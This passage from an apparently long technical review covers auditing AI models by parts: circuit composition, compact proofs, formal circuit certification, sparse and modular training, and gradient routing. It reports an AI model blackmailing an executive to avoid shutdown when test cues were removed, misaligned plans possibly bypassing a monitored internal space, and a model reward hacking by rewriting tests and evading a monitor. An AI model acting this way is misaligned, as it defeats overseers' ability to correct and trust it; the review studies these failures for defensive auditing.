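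Even a complete record of the J-space would be hard to interpret. The method names only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists active concepts without showing how they relate. A list containing "user", "assistant" and "deceive" would not show who was deceiving whom. A transformer also has no equivalent of memory protection to stop an unexpected component from reading or writing a message.

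Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs, but it did in 13 runs after they removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model's restraint therefore depended partly on signals that the situation was a test, although it still refrained in most runs without them. If an auditor certified a part responsible for such restraint without listing those signals among its inputs, the certificate would be valid for the test but might not apply in real use, where the signals could be absent.

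Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the shared J-space consists of clearly encapsulated modules, and they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect every misaligned plan. They suggest a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer uses the J-space, as already seems to happen with ordinary skills such as continuing a text in Spanish. An auditor can therefore treat the J-space as an interface for some kinds of reasoning, but would need a separate limit on what passes through the rest of the stream. Nobody has yet established such a limit for an emergent module.

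## Building a whole from parts: recombined circuits and formal proofs

An auditor who had isolated every part of a model would still need a way to draw conclusions about the whole from facts about the parts. Some researchers have tested this step by combining circuits and measuring what the combination can do. Others have used an explanation of a model's parts to prove a claim about the whole model.

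### Joining circuits for string editing

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations. Six of them work on a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

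The trained model was more than 95 percent accurate on each of these six. The researchers then found a circuit for each operation and wrote it as a binary mask. Each output value of an attention or MLP block gets a 1 if the circuit keeps it and a 0 if the researchers replace it with an average. Two circuits can then be joined by taking the union of their masks, which keeps a value if either circuit keeps it. For example, 1010 and 0011 combine to give 1011.

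| Circuits joined | Tested on | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | Fails | Fails | 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | Below 33% | Below 33% | 33% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |

The first row gives some support to the idea that circuits are reusable parts, but it also shows a problem with auditing them one at a time. The repeat and reverse circuits can echo a string when combined, but neither can do so alone, so separate tests would have missed this ability. Separate tests would also miss the failure in the last row, where the reverse circuit works well alone but loses more than half its accuracy when joined to the swap circuit.

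Neither circuit could echo on its own, but the full model had learned to do so in training. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards a region where the model can do another of its tasks. A simpler possibility is that the union contains more of what the full model uses to echo because it is larger than either circuit. Adding as many randomly chosen values to the repeat circuit as the union adds would help to distinguish these explanations.

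The result of a union also depends on the order of the circuits, because the averages that replace the omitted parts come from the first circuit's task. Part of the drop from 96 to 45 percent may therefore come from different averages rather than interference between the circuits.

Another result shows how an average can mislead an auditor. On the swap task, the copy circuit's output matched the full model's with an average score of 0.64 out of 1, but the score was 0.01 at the positions where swapping and copying give different answers. The average was much higher because most of a swapped string is the same as a copied one.

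### Merging 39 circuits from a speech model

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, merged far more circuits at once, starting with 39 from the speech model HuBERT. Each circuit detects one English vowel or consonant in a recording of a two-sound syllable. The string-editing results above come from the trained model, and Mondorf and colleagues used Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, only to check their search method. *CircuitTree* mistakenly describes their study as limited to toy models from Tracr.

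Simple unions of circuits worked badly for pairs of vowels. Some circuits kept 2 to 3 percent of the weights and others 15 to 20 percent, so the denser circuit dominated the union. Even circuits of similar density interfered, because a weight that one circuit needed could harm the other. Wei and colleagues rescaled the circuits to address the first problem. For the second, their algorithm goes through the model piece by piece and lets circuits share a piece only if every circuit's detection score stays within 0.02 of its score before merging. Otherwise, each circuit keeps its own version of the piece.

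The algorithm merges circuits into pairs, then merges the pairs into fours, and so on. The resulting tree records which pieces each group shares, so a later failed merge does not undo an earlier successful one. Merging 16 circuits this way takes 64 tests for each piece of the model. Merging them one at a time would take 135. For the 15 vowels, the circuits merged in a tree identified the right vowel 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent for the unmerged circuits and 77.9 percent when vowels were added one at a time.

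Wei and colleagues built a pipeline to transcribe whole syllables. A separate circuit decides whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, then the merged vowel and consonant modules fill the two slots. The pipeline got 64.8 percent of syllables right, compared with 66.0 percent with unmerged circuits. Almost all the pieces (99.5 percent) were shared by at least some circuits, but only 30.3 percent were shared by all of them.

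Merging therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but the ability to transcribe syllables came from a pipeline the researchers designed, so the study doesn't show that HuBERT itself combines sounds this way. Even without merging, the pipeline gets a third of syllables wrong, because it has to get the consonant, the vowel and their order right.

The merging procedure also avoids the step that a compositional audit depends on, predicting from separate tests which circuits will interfere. Wei and colleagues instead retested every affected circuit after each proposed change and rejected the changes that did harm. This is a sensible way to build a system, but an auditor has to judge the connections a model already has.

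### A proof about the largest of four numbers

Testing a combination of parts covers only the inputs tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of a model's parts could yield a proof about all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head, no MLP block and no layer normalisation.

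They wanted to prove statements of the form

$$\Pr_t\big[M(t)=\max(t)\big]\ge b,$$

where $M(t)$ is the model's answer to a sequence $t$ drawn at random. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, sequences and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 percent on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the model.

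A shorter proof uses how the model works. The attention head gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one. It then copies what it attends to into the output, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Take sequences that end in 40 and have three smaller numbers before it, such as 12, 7, 30, 40. If one ignores the small effects of position, the model prefers some wrong answer $w$ to 40 only if a sum with one term per number is positive. The term for a number $n$ is

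$$g(n)=e^{a(n)}\,\big(v(n)+d\big),$$

where $a(n)$ is its attention score, $v(n)$ is how strongly copying it favours $w$ over 40, and $d$ is the direct contribution of the last number. The sum can be rewritten as an average:

$$g(40)+g(12)+g(7)+g(30)=\tfrac13\sum_{n\in\{12,7,30\}}\big(g(40)+3g(n)\big).$$

Each term on the right is the result for a sequence with three copies of one number, such as 12, 12, 12, 40. If the model gets all three sequences right, every term is negative for every wrong answer, so the model must also get the mixed sequence right. Forty checks, one for each number below 40, are therefore enough to certify all 64,000 sequences of this kind.

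The full proof must also handle sequences that end in a smaller number, and it assumes worst-case effects of position. Its algorithm needs about 179,000 checks to cover the 16.8 million sequences. It also computes the model's internal tables once and reuses them, which saves much more work.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. If four of the 40 checks failed, the proof could certify only 36³, or 46,656, of the 64,000 sequences. The rest would have to count as errors, even if the model got them right.

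### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each model. The table gives averages for some of these strategies over the 151 models. The last three avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.92% |
| Repeated-number checks | 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.3% |
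| Worst cases taken separately, with a correction | 2 million (2²¹) | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2 million (2²¹) | 34.9% |
| A simplified direct path with a crude error bound | 2 million (2²¹) | 0.0003% |

The repeated-number proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The advantage grows with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the proof guaranteed 88.4 percent accuracy in under two minutes, while brute force would have taken about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

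The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they use the worst case for each part of the calculation separately. Suppose one part adds 5 to the right answer's lead when the last number is small and 1 when it is large, while another part does the reverse. The lead is always 6, but an analyst who knows only each part's worst case can guarantee only 2. The correction in the table recovers some of the lost accuracy by moving the variation the parts share into a single calculation.

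A compositional audit has the same weakness. If each contract records only its own part's worst case, the auditor can't tell that the worst cases never occur together. The assume-guarantee rule can still be sound, but the guarantee for the whole model may be too weak to use. To strengthen it, the auditor has to add information about other parts to the contracts.

One advantage of these proofs over an average test score is that they divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy on each group, so an auditor can see which inputs the guarantee covers. This matters when users can choose their inputs.

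### Errors with no known structure

The most important limit Gross and colleagues found concerns what remains after an explanation accounts for the main mechanism. In these models, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product has one dominant pattern, the preference for larger numbers. The first singular value, which measures that pattern's strength, averages about 7,800, while the second is about 13.

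The proof handles the dominant pattern exactly and has to bound the rest. For one model they examined closely, they first removed the strongest patterns from the four matrices, then compared three figures for the largest difference between two scores that the leftover error could cause:

| How they obtained the figure | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Computing the error exactly | Just under 1.85 |
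| Multiplying the four leftover matrices, then bounding the product | About 10.7 |
| Bounding each leftover matrix, then multiplying the bounds | About 43 |

The last method, the compositional one, bounds the error by multiplying the most that each of the four leftover matrices can stretch a vector. These factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which gives a product of about 30, and allowing for the difference between two scores adds a factor of √2. The bound is more than 20 times the true error because it assumes that each matrix receives the vector it stretches most. The real matrices don't line up this way, but Gross and colleagues found no way to show this without multiplying them, which means examining the combination.

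Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless noise and speculate that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't accumulate. If so, even with better descriptions of the parts, the worst-case error formula for a chain of stages would still give bounds far above the real error, and more layers would widen the gap. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic arguments about typical cases, which would give estimates instead of proofs.

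A follow-up, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), tries to produce such proofs automatically for models that write simple children's stories, the main one having 33 million parameters. The paper uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. One could then build a proof by predicting what each feature does on its own, layer by layer, and bounding the error that comes from features acting together.

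In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at an MLP neuron accounted for only about 30 percent of the feature activity there. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In one layer, with a suitable penalty, the strongest feature at each neuron recovered 63 percent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, up from 10 percent without the penalty. The story-writing model did not change, so the way researchers describe a network affects how separate its parts seem.

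Even so, the method gives informative bounds only within a single MLP layer. For the whole model, the accumulated error is so large that the bound gives no information about performance.

### Certifying that a circuit matches the model

Instead of proving something about a whole model, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit behaves like the model it came from. A circuit that matches the model on every tested input may still differ on inputs very close to them. They therefore require, for every input $z$ in a small region around each chosen example,

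$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta,$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit's output, $f_G$ the model's, and $\delta$ the permitted difference. To check this, they build a double network that runs the model and the circuit side by side on the same input. A verifier then computes limits on how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in the region.

They compared circuits found this way with circuits that an ordinary search had tested only on sample inputs. The models were small image classifiers.

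| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Certified circuits that held | Average size, sampled and certified | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

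Sizes are in neurons for the digits dataset and in convolutional filters for the others. The ordinary search took less than a second per circuit, but on every dataset more than half of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. Adding a few components fixed this.

Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit against a range of replacement values for the rest of the network. The range covers every set of values that the removed components could produce for inputs in a given region, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of ablation, such as zeros or averages. Finding each of these circuits for the photographs took about 90 minutes.

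They also examined when adding parts can break a working circuit. Suppose three parts output the bits $a$, $b$ and $b$, and the network combines them with exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If the right answer is $a$, the first part is enough. Adding the second part breaks the circuit, and adding the third repairs it because the two copies of $b$ cancel. An auditor who tested the three-part circuit by removing each part separately would conclude that all three are necessary, although the first is enough by itself.

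Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a circuit if two conditions hold. First, the certificate must cover replacement values from a region at least as large as the input region. Second, the possible activations must be closed under mixing, meaning that combining some components' activations from one input with other components' activations from another always gives a state that some input could produce. Joining two circuits certified for the same task is then safe. The second condition is hard to meet because activations in one part of a network usually restrict what can occur elsewhere. The result also concerns only how well a circuit matches the model on a given task, so it does not rule out new abilities on other tasks.

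### Replacing a mechanism so that a solver can check it

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) is the closest attempt to do this for a language model. Somani started with transformers of about 8,000 parameters that had two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket. For each task, he gave a solver the circuit and a short program that defines the right answer. The solver searched the declared domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers, for an input on which the two disagree. If it can show that none exists, the circuit matches the program on the whole domain, which here had 128 inputs per task.

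Somani then turned to a model the size of GPT-2 small, with some components replaced by simpler ones that suit a solver. He looked for circuits using one set of prompts and tested each choice once on fresh prompts:

| Prompts used in the search | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit right on | Bracket circuit right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

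The last bracket circuit was perfect only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. Small circuits were nearly right, which might be enough for a statistical audit but not for a proof, because a single exception makes a proof invalid.

Somani therefore changed the model, using a procedure he calls verified distillation. He replaced an attention head's learned way of choosing positions with a short program that chooses them using explicit rules about tokens and positions. He first retrained the whole model around two such programs. It regained the right behaviour, but removing both programs did not change its answers, because it could do the task by another route. He then froze every weight outside the programmed heads and trained only the weights that carry their output, which prevents training from creating a new route around the programs.

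The final circuit has three connections, leading from the input through the first MLP block and one programmed head to the output. Somani verified four properties:

- It chooses the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in the declared domain.
- It gives the same answer when irrelevant content changes within that domain.
- Each connection is necessary for half the prompts.
- Small changes to the final residual stream cannot alter its choice.

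The last property shows what a proof can add to running the prompts one by one. Let $m$ be the right mark's lead over the wrong one, and let $u_y$ and $u_t$ be the weights that turn the final stream into scores for the right and wrong marks. The choice cannot change as long as every number in the stream moves by less than

$$\rho=\frac{m}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If the lead is 3 and the differences add up to 200, the limit is 0.015. The smallest limit across the 1,280 prompts was about 0.0151. After Somani simplified the calculation, verifying all four properties took 67 seconds.

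The certificate applies to the circuit in the altered model, and Somani does not claim that the original head worked like the program. It also covers only the choice between two quotation marks, so the full model could still rank a third token above both. It doesn't cover other prompts either. Somani used all 1,280 prompts to build the circuit and set none aside to test whether it generalises, and the solver found a short input outside the domain on which the circuit fails.

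Even within the domain, the certified circuit is not the only cause of the model's behaviour. Before installing any programs, Somani removed the two heads they would replace, and the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. This backup route remained in the final model, and the certificate does not cover it.

In a separate experiment, Somani used a solver to test a proposed explanation without changing the circuit it described. The explanation was a program for tracking quotation marks. It had matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which the program gave the wrong mark. Auditors could use solvers this way to find errors in an explanation even when a full proof isn't feasible.

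### The distance to a deployed language model

Size is only part of the difficulty. The transformers in the largest-number study have about 8,300 weights each, while the smallest model in the 46-task study has 24 billion parameters, nearly three million times as many.

The repeated-number argument works because each number contributes a separate term to the result. With a second attention layer, the head would read vectors that already mix information from several numbers, so the terms would no longer be separate. Layer normalisation and MLP blocks also break the argument. MLP blocks are hard to explain even in small models, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that earlier accounts of networks that do modular arithmetic left the MLP block as a black box.

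The verified tasks also have exact right answers, such as the largest number or the matching quotation mark. A safety auditor would need an equally exact definition of, say, deceptive text, and would have to apply it to long outputs in which any token could appear at each step. A declared domain of 1,280 prompts would cover almost none of a deployed model's conversations. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to apply more widely as verifiers improve, but acknowledge that current tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

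Gross and colleagues suggest a way to use proofs without reaching that scale. If two explanations of a small model lead to proofs of the same length, the explanation that gives the tighter bound is probably closer to how the model works. An auditor could compare different ways of dividing a model into modules this way, and would learn whether the modules support conclusions about the whole model or only look plausible individually.

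## Models trained to be modular

Somani made one mechanism checkable by replacing part of a finished model. Developers could also train a model from the start so that its parts are easier to separate. Comparing such models with ordinary ones shows what emergent clusters lack and what developers must give up to provide it.

### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. If the residual stream has 1,000 channels (the individual numbers in its vector), each MLP neuron has 1,000 incoming connections and 1,000 outgoing ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the share of weights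 they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

To measure the effect of sparsity, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when they replaced everything outside it with average values. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges (single weights) as equally accurate circuits in a dense model with similar overall performance.

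Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit's few nodes. Performance fell sharply, so the rest of the model could not make up for the loss. By contrast, the ordinary models in the 46-task study still solved most problems with their top neurons replaced by average values. The comparison is loose because the Python tasks are much simpler. Gao and colleagues also say that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test, and that they would need a stricter one to be fully confident in the circuits.

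The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Together, the two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

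The other 32 could all be sources of leakage, but an auditor could at least list them. A zero weight rules out a direct connection on every possible input, without any testing. Ordinary clusters offer no comparable guarantee. Indirect influence through the shared channels is still possible.

The number of connections grows quickly with the difficulty of the task. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers left 59 more components out of their simplified account, and these have another 1,217 connections. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

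The researchers' explanation helped them find failures in the full model. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would leave out a bracket after a long nested list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

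The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### Descriptions of single weights

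Gao and colleagues chose the tasks before looking for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether someone could describe what each nonzero weight does without choosing a task. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to identify those places. One program might pick out words that follow a quotation mark.

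To test a program $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ applied, then computed

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing-\mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the intact model's average prediction loss, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight active only where $f$ applies. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, recovery is 0.8. A program $f$ passed if recovery was at least 0.75 and if activating the weight only where $f$ did not apply recovered at most 0.25. It also had to apply to no more than half the text, because a program that applied everywhere would have a recovery of 1.

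| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. In the dense models, almost all the descriptions that seemed to work failed on new text, so an auditor who didn't test them on new text would greatly overestimate how much of the model they understood.

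Even in the best sparse model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The descriptions also identify only where a weight matters, and a contract would have to specify what the weight contributes there as well.

### Expert groups in EMO

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) looked for a cheaper way to train modular models. They started from a mixture-of-experts design like Switch Transformer's, in which a component called the router chooses a few experts for each token. Their model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, and uses eight experts for each token. In an ordinary model of this kind, tokens in the same document may go to completely different experts, but EMO makes all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts.

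The router gives each token $t$ a probability $p_t(i)$ for each expert $i$. EMO averages these probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$D=\text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right).$$

The router then chooses each token's experts from $D$. A document usually stays on one subject, so experts that are often used together come to specialise in the same subjects, without anyone labelling the documents. When the researchers clustered tokens by which experts processed them, they found groups such as health and US politics. In an otherwise similar model trained in the usual way, they found groups such as prepositions and definite articles. Most of Goodfire's neuron communities also involved phrases, formatting and grammar.

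To test the groups, Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the experts most relevant to each subject in two sets of exam questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model's by about 10. With an eighth left, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15. The researchers needed only a handful of example questions to choose the experts.

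The full model scored only 42.8 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, so losing 3 points would erase about a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

These results show that a small group of experts can be sufficient for a subject, but not that the group is isolated. To test isolation, the researchers would have to remove the mathematics experts and check that mathematical ability disappears while other abilities remain. The researchers propose switching off groups of experts for uses such as child-facing apps, but only as future work. All subjects also share the attention heads and one expert that is always active, so a retained group is far from self-contained.

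While training EMO, the researchers varied the pool size $d$ at random between documents, so the model had already run with few experts before these tests. Ablation, by contrast, puts an ordinary model in a state it was not trained for.

In one experiment, a group of 32 experts was trained further on its own and then put back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the group by itself. An auditor who tested only the updated group would therefore overestimate how well it works in the full model.

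This modularity reduced overall performance only slightly. The full EMO model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the ordinary model on four of five groups of benchmarks and slightly higher on the fifth.

### Choosing where a model learns something

Ngo's module pruning requires researchers to find an unwanted module before they can delete it. With gradient routing, developers choose the module's location in advance. Training normally adjusts all of a model's weights in response to each example. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these adjustments so that examples of a chosen kind mainly changed a chosen region of the network. The model still used all its weights to make predictions until the researchers deleted that region after training.

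Gradient routing is most useful when developers can't label every unwanted example, because if they could, they could leave those examples out of the training data. The region trained on the labelled examples also helps to predict similar unlabelled ones, so the rest of the model tends to learn less from them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, they tried to remove the ability to predict stories about forests. When only some of those stories had labels, routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories did, but it also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

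Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the average loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by more, 1.94, on general educational text. Either the neurons had learned much more than virology or the rest of the model had come to depend on them.

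The researchers then trained the model briefly on general text to repair it. They also retrained it on two virology texts to see whether the lost knowledge would return easily. Afterward, the loss on virology text was 0.18 above its original level, meaning that the model gave the right token about 17 percent less probability on average. The loss on general text was 0.03 above its original level, or about 3 percent less probability. The removal was therefore selective only after further training, and that training would invalidate earlier checks on the weights it changed.

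Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method so that the model also practises working without the removable part:

| Training example | Weights it changes |
|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Only the removable part |
| Labelled as wanted | Only the rest, with the removable part switched off |
| Unlabelled | All of them |

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, then removed the weights meant to hold its Spanish. They measured how much Spanish the remaining weights had learned from unlabelled stories. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the remaining weights had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. They call this ratio leakage, but it measures what the wrong weights learned during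 training, not how the parts of the finished model influence each other.

The ratio stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. Even a low ratio can matter when there is a lot of data. With 40 percent of the text unlabelled, a ratio of 2 percent would be equivalent to almost 6 million tokens of ordinary training.

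They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The knowledge took 350 steps of retraining to return, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. Knowledge removed from a finished model by an unlearning method returned in only 50 steps. The researchers estimate that routing requires about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. They used loss on biology text as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which their models were too small to have.

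### Removing a tendency to cheat

The newest version, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to a behaviour called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code. The model had to return a solution and the test that would check it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. An automatic monitor caught tests that accepted any answer but missed subtler changes.

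When training penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped using trivial tests but learned to cheat in a way the monitor never detected. It deleted one of the puzzle's rules from the test in about 26 percent of attempts.

Ward and colleagues instead added two sets of new neurons to every MLP block, one to keep and one to delete after training. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged changed only the removable neurons, while training on all other attempts changed both sets. They also trained the neurons they planned to keep on separate coding problems that did not allow cheating. During training, the full model used trivial tests in up to 38 percent of attempts. After they deleted the removable neurons, the model almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they trained both sets on every attempt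 and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time.

The separation can fail because cheating that the monitor misses also changes the neurons that developers keep, and because useful skills can end up in the neurons they delete. In some of Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments, the method did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty. It is also unclear why routing works. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the removable weights, which supports absorption, but Ward and colleagues did not see as strong a separation in exploratory tests.

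They also used the method to train a 32-billion-parameter model on coding examples, half of which involved cheating. When the prompt told it to cheat, the trained model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while the untrained model cheated on about 30 percent of them. Without that prompt, the results were less clear because most of the methods compared led to cheating on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks. Each result came from a single training run. Ward and colleagues also mention that Roland and colleagues trained several removable parts around a shared core.

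Gradient routing avoids part of the problem of a compositional audit, because developers do not need a contract for a part they will delete and can test the remaining model as a whole. But the method does not help with abilities that a model needs to keep, such as reasoning about what other people believe, which a model can use both honestly and to deceive.

### Penalising long connections

A more direct approach is to penalise connections between groups during training, for example by adding a measure such as normalised cut to the loss. Brain-inspired modular training gives every neuron a position in space and penalises longer connections more heavily. It also periodically swaps neurons if that shortens their connections.

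In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes circuits easier to find. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and looked for circuits that detect circles or straight lines. The table shows how far each circuit's output was from the full network's, so lower is better. Plain sparsity here means a standard penalty on the size of weights, with no positions or swaps.

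| Training | Circles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| Plain sparsity | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 1.27 | 1.33 |

Brain-inspired training had the best results, but plain sparsity accounts for 86 percent of the improvement on circles and 99 percent on straight lines, where the difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. Circuit searches were at most 2 percent faster with brain-inspired training than with plain sparsity, and training with swaps needed about 1.5 times as much memory.

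Nainani considers the results strong evidence for the method, but they are weaker evidence that modularity itself helps, since most of the gain appeared without it. He trained only one network of each kind, so the margins of error do not cover differences between training runs. Béna and Goodman's results with toy networks are another reason not to expect much from modular wiring alone.

### Built-in parts or sparse guides

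These experiments suggest that auditable parts have to be designed. The ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost much of its accuracy even when Wang, Bhagia and Min used the best available method to choose which experts to keep. They argue that a model has to learn modularity in training. This may not require training a new model from scratch, since an ordinary model showed some signs of modularity after they trained it further with shared pools.

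But training a model to have distinct parts does not yet isolate them. EMO's experts can work without most of the others, and with gradient routing, developers know which neurons to delete, but neither method provides a list of what a part may receive from the rest of the model. Weight sparsity comes closest, because it leaves few enough direct connections that someone could check them, but it requires by far the most compute. None of the studies described here measured a part's causal isolation.

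The alternative is to keep the efficient dense model and use a sparse one to help interpret it. Gao and colleagues first tried this with what they call bridges. Before every attention and MLP block, a bridge translates activations between the two models in both directions. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation could start in one model, switch at a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same output as the dense model. This resembles Palumbo and colleagues' replaceability tests, with a sparse model in place of a short program.

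In one experiment, researchers used a bridge to carry changes from a sparse model into a dense model with four layers. They found a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second task, changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

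These tests show that a part of the sparse model can point to a way of controlling the dense one, but not that the dense model does the task in the same way or has no other route to the answer. The two models could also agree on average but differ on rare inputs. A bridge is therefore better suited to suggesting experiments on the dense model than to transferring a certificate from the sparse model to it. For example, researchers found the long-list failure in a sparse model and could then test dense models for it directly.

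Compute also limits this approach. Gao and colleagues consider that explaining a leading model's behaviour on all its training data would take too much compute to be practical. They suggest instead training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would take much less compute, but the sparse model would learn to match the dense one only on that text. If the dense model also behaved deceptively during an ordinary coding job, the sparse model might not show it.

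## Whether safety-relevant behaviour stays inside modules

Researchers have so far found groups of components for grammar, arithmetic and broad domains such as social reasoning. An auditor cares more about whether a model deceives its users, intends harm or pursues a hidden goal. These traits might have modules of their own, or they might affect how the model handles every subject. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which models trained to misbehave in one subject began to misbehave in others.

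### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

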